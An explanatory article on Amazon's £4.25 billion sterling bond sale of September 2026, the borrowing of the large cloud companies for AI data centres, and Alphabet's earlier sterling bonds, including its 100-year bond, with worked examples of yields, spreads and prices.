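# Amazon's first sterling bond and the large cloud companies' borrowing in foreign currencies

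## How bond sales work and why cloud companies now need them

Amazon, the US retailer and cloud-computing company, raised £4.25 billion (about $5.8 billion) in its first sale of sterling bonds on 9 September 2026, Bahceli reported for Reuters in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Earlier in the year, Amazon had sold its first bonds in euros, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owed $100 billion across six major currencies by June, according to a statement by its finance chief cited in *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* by Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss. The money helps pay for data centres, the warehouses of computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

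Both companies are hyperscalers, the industry's word for the largest operators of cloud data centres, which rent out computing power over the internet. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank (ECB) blog, lists five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For most of their history these companies paid for their buildings and machines out of their own earnings, but in 2026 they became among the world's largest borrowers.

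### What the buyer of a bond gets

A bond is a loan in small, equal pieces that investors can trade. Each piece has a face value, which the borrower repays on a fixed date, called the bond's maturity. Until then the borrower pays yearly interest, called the coupon, which is a fixed percentage of the face value. A bond with a face value of £100 and a coupon of 5% pays £5 a year and repays the £100 at maturity.

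The coupon never changes, but the bond's price does. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns on the price they paid if they hold the bond until the borrower repays it. Someone who pays £100 for a three-year bond with a 5% coupon earns 5%. Someone who pays £98 gets the same payments for less money and earns about 5.7%. Yields therefore rise when prices fall.

Investors compare the yield on a company's bond with a benchmark in the same currency. In pounds the benchmark is usually the yield on a gilt, a British government bond, with a similar maturity. The difference between the two yields is called the spread and is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a gilt yields 4.80% and a company's bond 5.80%, the spread is 100 basis points. This is the extra yield investors require to lend to the company rather than to the government. Because gilt yields reflect general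 interest rates in Britain, a company can pay a high yield even when its spread is narrow, as Amazon did in pounds. In euros and several other currencies the benchmark is more often a swap rate, the fixed rate that banks quote for exchanging fixed interest payments for floating ones, and a spread over swaps is not directly comparable with a spread over gilts.

Spreads depend partly on credit ratings, the grades that agencies give borrowers. A rating of BBB- or better is investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Duquerroy and colleagues note that hyperscalers are often rated AA- or higher, while most companies that sell bonds in the euro area fall between A and BBB. Oracle is weaker than the other hyperscalers, and by July 2026 S&P had cut its rating to BBB-, the last step above junk, according to the Chinese news report *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (中财网, 2026).

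### From hiring the banks to closing

A company that wants to sell bonds first hires a few banks, called lead managers, to find buyers. The banks then announce the sale to the market, often only a day ahead. *Amazon hires banks for first ever sterling bond sale* (The Star, 2026) reports that a memo of 8 September 2026 announced Amazon's sterling sale without stating how much money Amazon wanted. Leaving the size open is sensible because nobody yet knows how much investors will want to buy.

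Take an invented company, Larchfield, that wants to borrow about £500 million for ten years when the ten-year gilt yields 4.80%. In the morning its banks publish price guidance, the spread they first suggest to investors, of 120 basis points over the gilt, which gives a yield of 6.00%. Fund managers, insurers and pension funds send in bids, whose total is the order book. By midday the book is £2 billion, four times what Larchfield needs, so it can pay less and the banks cut the spread to 100 basis points. Some investors withdraw because of the lower yield, and the book shrinks to £1.5 billion. Larchfield sells £500 million of bonds. The cover ratio, which is the order book divided by the amount sold, is 3, and investors receive on average a third of what they bid for.

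The banks then add the final spread to the current gilt yield to get a yield of 5.80%. They set the coupon at a rounder 5.75%, so buyers pay slightly less than face value, about £99.63 for every £100. At closing, some days later, the investors pay roughly £498 million and receive their bonds. Larchfield will pay £28.75 million in interest every year and repay £500 million at the end. The cut of 20 basis points during the day saves it about £1 million a year.

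Large borrowers usually sell bonds of several maturities at once. Each part of the sale, called a tranche, has its own maturity, size and coupon, and may attract different investors. A pension fund with payments to make in 2045, for example, has little use for a three-year bond. Amazon's sterling sale had four tranches, with maturities from three to 19 years.

Cover ratios appear in nearly every news report on a bond sale, but they are better for comparing similar sales than for measuring how much money investors are ready to lend. Investors pay nothing to enter a bid, and one who expects to receive a third of its bid has a reason to ask for three times what it wants. Order books are therefore large partly because investors expect them to be. The ratio also depends on how far the banks cut the spread and how many bonds the company decides to sell. The spread at which the bonds trade in the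 following weeks is firmer evidence of demand, because it comes from actual purchases.

When a US company sells a bond in a foreign currency, most often the euro, traders call it a reverse Yankee. (A Yankee is a foreign company's bond for the US market.) The steps of the sale are much the same, but the benchmark and many of the buyers are different.

### Spending that has outgrown the cash

Until recently, the hyperscalers made only modest use of bond sales. Strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026, according to the US Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, as summarised in Chinese in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The five companies together sold less than $50 billion of bonds in every year from 2018 to 2024, according to the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities. Its figure is taken from 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026), a short machine-written digest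 of the broker's research.

AI data centres then drove up the cloud companies' capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived things such as land, buildings and servers. The bank BNP Paribas estimated in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending would reach about $725 billion in 2026, nearly double the level of mid-2025. Analysts told Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss that it was rising faster than operating cash flow, the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in. The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026) gives a narrower figure of more than $650 billion for the plans of the four largest US technology firms.

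Both figures predate an increase in Amazon's spending plan. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025, and he kept to the new figure in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter alone. The combined total for 2026 is therefore more likely to end above the June estimate than below it.

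Amazon's accounts show the change. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending, and when it is negative, the company must find money elsewhere. The table below uses Amazon's results for the first quarter (Amazon, 2026), the second quarter (Amazon, 2026) and the third quarter (Amazon, 2026). The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Twelve months to the end of | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Net purchases of property and equipment ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
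|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Over the year, operating cash flow grew by 29%, while purchases grew by 82%. As recently as 2024, Amazon had $38.2 billion of free cash flow.

Amazon is borrowing while it is profitable. Its operating income in the third quarter was $28.1 billion, at the highest margin in its history, and sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose 39%. Net income is a poorer guide to what Amazon can afford, because it includes investment gains that add nothing to operating cash flow. The $62.6 billion of net income reported for the second quarter included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from Amazon's stake in the AI company Anthropic.

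Amazon borrows because it wants to build faster than its earnings allow, and it expects customers to fill the new data centres. Jassy projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Bondholders will earn only their coupons if the plan succeeds, but may lose money if it fails badly. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about some corporate bets on AI, whose risks look more like those of shares although the companies have to repay a fixed sum.

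The need extends beyond one year. The OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries, puts the projected capital spending of nine large technology companies at $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If bonds paid for half of it, the nine would sell about $410 billion a year. Companies worldwide, including banks, sold $6.8 trillion of bonds in 2025, so the market could in principle absorb that much, though investors might demand wider spreads than in early 2026.

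Amazon's debt has grown very quickly. Its annual filing, in the copy on edgar.tools, lists $68.0 billion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, including $15.0 billion sold that November. By about the start of August 2026 the total was $140.73 billion, up $90.48 billion in a year, according to The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* (2026). That total may be too low. The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026) reports that Amazon has raised more than $92 billion since January, which, added to the $68.0 billion, makes about $160 billion before repayments. Repayments of old bonds could explain part of the gap, as could new bonds not yet in The DESK's data.

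The average spread on Amazon's bonds doubled over the same year, from 38.1 to 76.8 basis points. Some of that increase may come from the maturities of the new bonds, since investors usually want a wider spread for a longer loan.

### How much the group has borrowed

The data company LSEG counted more than $200 billion of new hyperscaler debt in 2026 by 9 September, more than double the total for all of 2025. At about the same time, Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026) reported $223 billion. Tianfeng Securities counted $228.8 billion for the five companies by 8 October. The latest figure, from late November, is a range of $228 billion to $296 billion in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Its low end nearly matches Tianfeng's October number, so the range may partly reflect counts that stopped on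 different days.

Some published totals are much larger, mostly because they cover more borrowers. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese report from the end of October, includes the developers that build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers, and gives a total of nearly $368 billion, more than six times the figure for the same months of 2025. (EconoTimes gives the same $368 billion as a total for investment-grade bonds only.) A sixfold rise can be consistent with LSEG's doubling because the comparison leaves out the last two months of 2025, when the hyperscalers were already borrowing heavily; Amazon, for example, sold $15.0 billion of bonds that November. The same report ranks Amazon as the world's fourth-largest seller of bonds in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. The ranking presumably omits government auctions, through which France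 alone sells several times as much debt in a year as Amazon has sold.

In July, 中财网 reported that Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion of AI-related debt and attributed about 40% of it to direct sales by the large cloud companies. That share is about $196 billion, close to the figure LSEG found seven weeks later. The two firms disagree much less about these companies' own bonds than about what else counts as AI-related debt.

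The Federal Reserve's still broader measure put debt for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Fortune). According to EconoTimes, the measure includes public sales and Rule 144A securities, which only large institutions may buy, but excludes debt that borrowers negotiate privately with a few lenders under Section 4(a)(2). Some firms' totals may therefore include a private data-centre loan that others omit.

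A count of the bonds a company has sold itself can also miss money it raises through other entities. In the summer of 2026, for example, Meta raised money for a data centre in Texas through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for that one project, according to The DESK. Bond totals also exclude leases and guarantees. The Federal Reserve found that seven companies (the five hyperscalers and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom) had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments. It cautions that these sums are not directly comparable with debt, partly because they add up payments due over many years without discounting them to present value.

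## Amazon's sterling sale of September 2026

Amazon announced its sterling sale on Tuesday 8 September and finished it the next day. Credit Flow Research's *MANDATE* reproduces the notice to investors, which names J.P. Morgan, Barclays, HSBC and NatWest as lead managers. Three of the four are British, and they presumably brought contacts among insurers and pension funds. The notice lists maturities of three, six, 12 and 19 years. Amazon kept to these but did not set the amount until the last hours of the sale.

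### The day of the sale

On Wednesday morning the banks gave initial price guidance of about 70 basis points over gilts for the three-year bonds, 90 for the six-year, 105 for the 12-year and 110 for the 19-year, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *Amazon starts selling first sterling bonds* (2026). Conditions were not ideal, because Amazon's previous sale, a $25 billion offering in July, had drawn weaker demand than usual. European shares were also under pressure that morning as renewed US-Iran strikes drove up energy prices, according to the market headlines on Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) plans to issue multiple series of sterling-denominated notes*.

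The sale grew as orders came in. About three hours after it opened, Newsquawk carried a report that Amazon wanted at least £3 billion. After setting the final spreads, the banks expected to sell £1 billion of each maturity, or £4 billion in all, according to Credit Flow Research's *UPDATE (CORRECTION)* (2026). Amazon then added £250 million to the three-year tranche. The table below combines the final terms in Credit Flow Research's *LAUNCHED* (2026) with the yields a lead manager gave Bahceli.

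| | 3-year | 6-year | 12-year | 19-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | £1.25bn | £1bn | £1bn | £1bn |
| Maturity date | 14 Sept 2029 | 14 Sept 2032 | 14 Sept 2038 | 14 Sept 2045 |
| Price guidance (basis points over gilts) | about 70 | about 90 | about 105 | about 110 |
| Final spread (basis points over gilts) | 53 | 75 | 90 | 93 |
| Benchmark gilt | 4⅛%, July 2029 | 4¼%, June 2032 | 3¾%, Jan 2038 | 3½%, Jan 2045 |
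| Yield | about 5.2% | between 5.2% and 6.7% | between 5.2% and 6.7% | about 6.7% |
| Amazon may repay at face value in | the last month | the last 2 months | the last 3 months | the last 6 months |

The banks cut the spread by 17 basis points on the shortest and longest bonds and by 15 on the two in between. This saves Amazon about £6.8 million a year while all four bonds are outstanding, and about £66 million in total if each runs to maturity. The three-year bond had the largest proportional cut, almost a quarter of the initial spread, and was the one Amazon enlarged. Demand was therefore probably strongest for that bond, although the lead managers gave Reuters only a total for the four order books.

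The 19-year bond was the more doubtful part of the sale. The Next Web quotes Robert Schiffman and Suchi Trivedi of Bloomberg Intelligence as calling it a test of whether investors would lend for longer to meet the capital needs of AI. Investors accepted a spread only three basis points wider than on the 12-year bond, whereas they required 22 basis points more on the six-year bond than on the three-year. Buyers may have had few worries about Amazon in the 2040s. It is at least as likely that some needed long bonds in pounds and had few to choose from, since British pension schemes and insurers have payments to make decades ahead.

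### Why orders fell as the spread narrowed

Bahceli reported in *Amazon set to raise over $5 billion in first sterling bond sale* that orders had passed £12 billion while Amazon still expected to sell £4 billion. The final order book was £10.65 billion, about 11% smaller. A Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *亞馬遜丨首次發行英鎊債 傳已獲逾1234億認購* (2026), gives £11.65 billion. That may be a count taken while investors were withdrawing orders, or a misprint of the final total, since the two differ by one digit.

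Some investors normally withdraw their bids as the spread narrows. A fund manager might consider 80 basis points over gilts a fair spread for a six-year loan to Amazon. At the guidance of 90, the new bond looks cheap and the manager bids. At 75 it looks expensive, and the manager can do better by buying another company's bond or waiting for one of Amazon's existing bonds to fall in price. Many investors therefore attach a minimum spread to their bids, which lapse if the banks set a lower one. An insurer that needs sterling income in 2045 may be as willing to buy at 93 basis points as at 110.

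Traders who hope to sell at a profit within days have another reason to drop out. Their profit depends on Amazon selling the bonds slightly below their later trading price, and each cut in the spread reduces that discount. After an earlier Amazon sale in dollars, a banker told 9fin, a credit-market news service, that as a bond approaches fair value, "investors get more price sensitive and they jump out". The banker added that investors could be choosy with Amazon because they expected another sale the following year.

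Losing £1.35 billion of bids in exchange for a lower interest bill was a good trade for Amazon. It had bids for £12 billion and meant to sell £4 billion of bonds, so it was going to leave about £8 billion unfilled anyway. But some unfilled demand is useful, because investors who receive fewer bonds than they wanted may buy more afterwards and so support the price. If the banks cut the spread until the orders only just cover the sale, the bonds are likely to fall in price on the first day, and investors will remember that at the next sale.

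*亚马逊首次发行英镑债券，筹集42.5亿英镑*, a short Chinese report from 钛媒体, reports that Amazon enlarged the sale even though orders had dropped. Amazon could do this because enough bids remained at the new spread.

The cover ratio fell from about 3 to 2.5 over the day. Roughly two-thirds of the fall came from withdrawn orders and the rest from the extra £250 million of bonds. If Amazon had stopped at £3 billion, the ratio would have been more than 3.5 with the same final order book.

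Gordon Shannon of TwentyFour Asset Management nevertheless saw a warning in the level of demand, which was well below the fivefold demand for Alphabet's sterling bonds in February. He told Bahceli that investors were worried about sustained borrowing by hyperscalers and that "demand is not unlimited". The sale is better evidence that demand is limited than that investors are worried about sustained borrowing. The shrinking order book shows that demand depends on price, as with any bond, but not whether investors left because they already held too much hyperscaler debt or because they wanted more than 75 basis points.

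### The terms of the loan

Some terms are common to all four tranches. The following table takes them from Credit Flow Research.

| Term | Amazon's sterling bonds |
|---|---|
| Lead managers | Barclays, HSBC, J.P. Morgan and NatWest |
| Credit ratings | A1 from Moody's, AA from S&P, AA- from Fitch, all with a stable outlook |
| Interest | Fixed coupons, which Amazon pays twice a year |
| Investors' claim | Senior unsecured |
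| Closing | 14 September 2026, three working days after pricing |
| Smallest purchase | £100,000, then steps of £1,000 |
| Registration and law | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); New York law |
| Listing | Nasdaq Bond Exchange |
| Early repayment | Make-whole call, then at face value shortly before maturity |
| Use of the money | General corporate purposes |

Although the bonds are in sterling, Amazon registered them with the US regulator and listed them on an American exchange, and New York law would govern any dispute over them. The minimum purchase of £100,000 keeps out most private savers, and the banks aimed the sale at professional investors.

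The bonds are "senior unsecured", which means that if Amazon failed, investors would rank alongside its other ordinary lenders and ahead of its shareholders. No building or server serves as security, so the bonds are a loan to the whole of Amazon, including its shops and its advertising business, rather than to a data centre. That matters most to buyers of the 19-year bonds, which will long outlast the chips Amazon is now buying.

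Moody's rates Amazon A1, equivalent to A+ on the scale that S&P and Fitch use. That is one step below Fitch's rating and two below S&P's. All three ratings are far above junk.

Amazon says the money is for general purposes, such as repaying debt, buying other companies, capital spending and buying back shares. Companies usually word this clause loosely so that they can decide later how to spend the money. Amazon has not promised to spend it on AI, but news reports, including the one in 信報財經新聞, connect the sale with AI. This is reasonable, because spending on data centres is the main reason Amazon needs to borrow.

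Amazon may repay a tranche at any time, but until shortly before maturity it must do so through a make-whole call. This requires it to pay investors the present value of all remaining interest and principal, discounted at a rate close to the current yield on government bonds, or face value if that is more. When gilt yields fall, the present value rises, and the higher payment offsets most of what Amazon would save by refinancing. If the discount rate dropped to 4% soon after the sale, Amazon would have to pay about £136 for every £100 of 19-year bonds, which have a coupon near 6.7%.

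The right to repay the bond at face value near the end of its term, known as a par call, is mainly a convenience. Amazon can choose a good time to refinance within a six-month window in 2045, instead of having to find £1 billion by a fixed day in September. It has still accepted the British interest rates of September 2026 for up to 19 years, unless it uses swaps to exchange its payments for different ones.

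### How much of the yield came from Britain

Amazon's three-year bond yielded about 5.2%, a spread of 0.53 percentage points over its benchmark gilt, so the gilt yielded about 4.67%. The 19-year bond yielded about 6.7%, a spread of 0.93 points, so its benchmark gilt yielded about 5.77%. The gilt figures could be wrong by about 0.05 points because the published bond yields are rounded.

The British government's borrowing rate therefore made up about 90% of the yield on the shortest bond and 86% of the yield on the longest. Investors required 1.5 percentage points more from Amazon for 19 years than for three. The difference in gilt yields accounted for 1.1 points of that, and Amazon's wider spread over gilts accounted for the other 0.4.

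The 6.7% therefore does not show that investors doubted Amazon. The Next Web considered even the initial guidance of 70 basis points on the three-year bond a normal premium for a company of Amazon's standing, and Amazon paid less. *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (Business Quarter, 2026) points out that even strong credit quality cannot fully protect a company from changes in government bond yields.

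These yields and the range of maturities, from three to 19 years, are specific to this sale. In June, for example, Amazon sold Canadian-dollar bonds with coupons from 3.4% to 5% and maturities of up to 30 years, according to its *Final Term Sheet* (2026). Its credit rating was much the same then, but interest rates were lower in Canada than in Britain.

### Why gilt yields were so high

The benchmark for Amazon's longest bond was a 2045 gilt with a 3.5% coupon. Governments normally set a new bond's coupon close to the yield investors require at the time, so 3.5% is roughly what Britain paid for long-term borrowing when it first issued the gilt. By September 2026, investors required about 5.77% from the same bond. At that yield, £100 of its face value was worth about £75.

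A gilt auction shortly before Amazon's sale fits this estimate. The Debt Management Office, which runs the auctions, sold a bond due in 2056 at a yield of 5.82%. That was the highest yield at any of its auctions since it began work in 1998, according to SentiSense's *Amazon Prepares First Sterling Bond Sale as Debt Costs Rise*, a machine-written market summary.

Investors in gilts worry less about a British default than about what their pounds will be worth, because the government borrows in a currency that its own central bank issues. They also compare a gilt with lending for a few months at a time and renewing the loan, which earns roughly the interest rate set by the Bank of England. The yield on a three-year gilt therefore stays fairly close to the average Bank of England rate that investors expect over those three years. A 19-year gilt has to yield more than the expected average rate,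 because nobody can reliably forecast inflation or government borrowing in the 2040s.

Energy prices were one source of pressure on gilts in September 2026. KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale* appeared beside a headline about oil above $100 a barrel. Britain imports much of its energy, and higher energy prices make heating, transport and most goods more expensive. Investors then expect the Bank of England to keep interest rates higher for longer, and they pay less for gilts, whose coupons do not rise with prices. That morning's news can explain only a small part of the level of gilt yields, since the auction at 5.82% came before it.

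Other causes had been building up for years. The British government sells very large amounts of new gilts each year to cover its deficits and replace old debt. The Bank of England bought gilts on a huge scale after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, but in 2022 it began to reduce its holdings, which left more for private investors to buy. Both tend to push yields up, particularly on long gilts. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

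The hyperscalers may have contributed slightly to the rise in borrowing costs. Bahceli reports that their heavy borrowing over the summer added to pressure on bond markets generally, where costs had already risen sharply. Amazon's £4.25 billion sale alone can have had little effect on gilts, because the government sells many times that amount of them in a year.

### What Amazon pays each year

Weighted by the amounts sold, the bonds have an average maturity of 9.6 years and an average spread over gilts of about 76 basis points. The spread is modest, costing Amazon £32.4 million a year while all four tranches are outstanding. If gilt yields had been one percentage point lower on 9 September, with the same spreads, Amazon would have saved £42.5 million a year, more than the spread costs.

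Interest on the full £4.25 billion would cost between £236 million and £266 million a year if the yields on the middle two tranches lie between the 5.2% on the three-year bonds and the 6.7% on the 19-year bonds. The three-year bonds cost about £65 million a year and the 19-year bonds about £67 million, while each of the middle two tranches would cost between £52 million and £67 million. The spread makes up roughly an eighth of the total.

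At the exchange rate on the day of the sale, the middle of that range is about $340 million a year, a little over 1% of the $28.1 billion operating income that Amazon later reported for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Amazon can easily afford this loan, but the sterling bonds are only about 6% of what it has borrowed in 2026.

Amazon's yearly interest bill will fall as the tranches mature. It has to repay £1.25 billion in 2029, and £1 billion each in 2032, 2038 and 2045. By 2045 it will have paid about £1.27 billion in interest on the £1 billion of 19-year bonds. About £177 million of that will come from Amazon's spread over gilts, and the other £1.1 billion from the gilt yield on the day of the sale.

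## Alphabet's sterling sale and the British buyers of long bonds

Amazon was the second hyperscaler to borrow in pounds. Alphabet was the first, on 10 February 2026, when gilt yields were lower. It raised £5.5 billion in five tranches, and some of its bonds were far longer than any Amazon sold, with the last maturing in 2126. The previous record for a corporate bond sale in sterling was National Grid's £3 billion in 2016, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Including a dollar sale the day before and a Swiss franc sale the same day, Alphabet borrowed almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours.

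The table below uses figures that Bysouth (2026) listed in *New Issue Performance* for the broker ADMISI ten days after the sale. Orders equal the cover ratio times the amount sold, and spreads are in basis points over gilts.

| Maturity | Amount sold | Coupon | Spread at sale | Cover ratio | Orders | Spread on 20 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2029 | £750m | 4.125% | 45 | 4.9 | £3.7bn | 40 |
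| November 2032 | £1.25bn | 4.625% | 55 | 3.8 | £4.8bn | 54 |
| November 2041 | £1.25bn | 5.5% | 55 | 3.5 | £4.4bn | 56 |
| February 2058 | £1.25bn | 5.875% | 60 | 5.7 | £7.1bn | 64 |
| February 2126 | £1bn | 6.125% | 120 | 9.8 | £9.8bn | 123 |

The orders add up to £29.7 billion, consistent with the total of just under £30 billion in GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026). More than half of that amount was for the two longest bonds, which made up only 41% of the sale. Alphabet pays about £292 million a year in interest on all five tranches, or 5.3% of what it borrowed. Amazon pays roughly 5.9% on loans that are much shorter on average.

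Nick Hayes of BNP Paribas Asset Management pointed out that orders for Alphabet's sterling bonds exceeded the total of senior sterling bonds that companies sold in 2025, according to City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. Comparing orders with sales makes Alphabet's sale look bigger than it was, but the £5.5 billion it sold still equalled at least 18% of the 2025 total.

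### The 100-year bond

News reports give very different order books for the 100-year bond. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* (2026) reports more than £5.75 billion of orders for an expected £750 million of bonds, while City AM reports £9.5 billion for £1 billion. The figures almost certainly come from different stages of the sale. Orders rose from 7.7 times the expected amount to between 9.5 and 9.8 times the final amount, even though Alphabet sold a third more than planned. Orders for the whole sale also grew, from £24 billion in an earlier Gulf Times report to nearly £30 billion.

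The coupon is 6.125%, both in Bysouth's list and in the final term sheet that Reuters saw, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*. RTÉ also gives a yield of 6.05%, which is consistent with that coupon if Alphabet pays interest once a year. Investors paid £99.73 for every £100 of face value, so they would earn slightly more than the coupon, 6.14% a year. That is equivalent to 6.05% under the convention for gilts, which pay interest every six months.

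The 100-year bond's spread of 120 basis points was measured against the gilt due in 2073, the longest there is, according to a column by Marcus Ashworth carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). (Bloomberg's report names ten-year gilts, probably by mistake.) That gilt yielded about half a percentage point less than 30-year gilts, so City AM could describe the same bond as only about 70 basis points above the 30-year gilt. The 100-year bond yielded only about 0.16 percentage points more than the 2058 bond, even though the table shows a spread twice as large, at 120 basis points against 60. Investors therefore asked for very little extra yield to lend for another 68 years.

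One reason is that the later payments are worth almost nothing today. At a yield of 6.14%, the £1 billion that Alphabet must repay in 2126 accounts for about £2.6 million of what investors paid. About 95% of the bond's value comes from the interest due in the first 50 years. The price therefore depends much more on whether Alphabet will still be paying in the 2050s than on whether it will exist in 2126.

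TechRepublic cites the US retailer J.C. Penney, which went bankrupt 23 years after selling a 100-year bond. If Alphabet also went bankrupt after 23 years and its bondholders recovered nothing, the interest they had received would have a present value of about three-quarters of the purchase price, so they would lose about a quarter of their investment.

Investors also have little contractual protection. Many technology companies' bonds include covenants, which are promises that restrict the borrower, such as a requirement to earn enough to cover its interest. According to RTÉ, analysts at the research firm Covenant Review found no meaningful covenants in Alphabet's new bonds, and nothing to stop Alphabet from later ranking other lenders ahead of these bondholders. The analysts considered Alphabet a low-risk borrower but thought it set a bad precedent. The omission matters most for the longest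 bond, because its owners cannot know who will run the company in 30 years.

### What a rise in yields does to the price

A bond's price is the present value of its remaining payments. For a bond that pays a coupon *C* once a year for *n* years and then repays £100, the price at a yield *y* is

*P* = (*C* / *y*) × (1 − (1 + *y*)^−*n*) + 100 × (1 + *y*)^−*n*.

If *C* = 6.125 and *n* = 100, the price is exactly £100 at a yield of 6.125%. At 7.125%, the coupons are worth £85.88 and the final repayment 10 pence, so the price is £85.98. A rise of one percentage point in the yield therefore lowers the price by about 14%, while a fall of one point raises it by about 19%.

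The same one-point rise takes less than 3% off the price of Alphabet's three-year bond, but nearly 13% off the 2058 bond. The 100-year bond is therefore only slightly riskier in this respect than a bond a third as long. Piers Ronan of Truist Securities made much the same point to Reuters and considered it a reason to buy.

The high coupon explains this, because it returns money to investors early. Ashworth notes that they get back what they paid in less than 17 years. Austria's 100-year bond, sold in 2017, has a coupon of 2.1%, and a one-point rise from its original yield would cut the price by 31%. GlobalCapital reported in February that the yield had risen by more than that, from 2.112% to 3.68%, and that the price had fallen to €58.60 per €100.

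Alphabet's bond soon fell as well. It had risen to £101.87 by 20 February, but on 23 July it traded below £90 for the first time, at £89.98, according to TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* (2026), a short Chinese market report. That is almost 10% less than investors paid in February. *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026), published in City AM that morning, put the loss at just over 7%, presumably from an earlier price.

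Lyon attributes the fall to the Iran war, which raised expected inflation, and to growing doubts about the hyperscalers' profits. The war seems to have mattered more. At £89.98, the bond yields about 0.65 percentage points more than it did at the sale. TMTPost reports that its spread reached as much as 139.8 basis points, about 20 more than in February. If that figure uses the same kind of benchmark, higher gilt yields account for at least two-thirds of the loss, and investors who bought very long gilts instead would also have done badly.

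Some investors had objected to the bond for a different reason. Alex Ralph of Nedgroup Investments told Bloomberg that 100-year bonds tend to appear at the top of a market. GlobalCapital gives the example of Rabobank, a Dutch bank that sold one in 2010 and lost its AAA rating the next year. But such sales are so rare that a few bad examples prove little. GlobalCapital also notes that most earlier ones were sold when interest rates were very low, whereas Alphabet sold its bond at a yield above 6%.

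### Why pension funds and insurers want long bonds

A final-salary pension scheme promises its members an income for life, so it owes money decades ahead. Suppose a scheme must pay £10 million in 32 years. If it can earn 6% a year, it needs £1.55 million today. If yields fall to 5%, it needs £2.10 million, or 35% more, although the pensions have not changed. A scheme that holds three-year bonds would gain less than 3% on them, leaving a large shortfall. Long bonds rise much more when yields fall, so they cover more of the shortfall.

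When yields rise, a pension scheme's bonds lose value, but the scheme needs less money to meet its promises. A pension fund that bought Alphabet's 100-year bond in February may therefore have been fairly relaxed about the fall in its price by July, unlike a hedge fund that had hoped to sell at a profit.

Life insurers have similar obligations because they sell annuities, which also pay an income for life, and many have taken over the pension promises of British companies. Ashworth expects the buyers of the 100-year bond were mainly final-salary schemes and reinsurers, the firms that insure other insurers. He thinks reinsurers may even have asked for the bond in advance, because very long assets can reduce the capital that regulators require them to hold. This is an informed guess, since neither Alphabet nor its banks have published a list of buyers.

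He also suggests that a fund can buy a few extremely long bonds and keep the rest of its money in ten-year bonds, which are easier to trade. This works well with a bond like Austria's but less well with Alphabet's, which reacts to interest rates only a little more than the 2058 bond does.

Britain's Debt Management Office has shifted its sales towards shorter gilts in recent years, and it sells no significant amount of 100-year debt. Investors who need payments in the 2050s and beyond therefore have somewhat fewer new gilts to choose from, which should help companies that sell long bonds.

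But the effect was probably modest, because the government moved to shorter gilts partly in response to weaker demand. Most final-salary schemes no longer accept new members, and they need fewer very long bonds as their members grow older. Ashworth says the government does not sell 100-year gilts because demand from pension funds and life insurers is not consistent. There can be enough buyers for a single £1 billion sale of such bonds but not for several billion pounds' worth every year.

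Long gilts are not rare in absolute terms either. According to SentiSense, the auction of 2056 gilts shortly before Amazon's sale raised £4.25 billion, the same amount Amazon raised from all four of its tranches.

GlobalCapital describes a shortage of long corporate bonds in pounds, and Nicholas Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters that insurers and pension funds had relatively few to buy. An insurer that has promised fixed incomes can match them with gilts, but it earns more from bonds that pay a spread over gilts. Only a strong company can issue such bonds for 30 years or longer without worrying the insurer's regulator. Alphabet, rated Aa2 by Moody's and AA+ by S&P, was well placed to do so.

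### How Amazon's sale compares

Gordon Shannon based his remark that demand "is not unlimited" on Amazon's cover ratio of 2.5, compared with 5.4 for Alphabet. In February his colleague at TwentyFour, Jack Daley, had expected large demand for Alphabet's bonds, particularly because a sale of that size would make up a bigger part of the sterling bond index, according to Gulf Times. Many funds aim to hold roughly what the index contains, so they have to buy some of any large new bond, which should have helped Amazon too.

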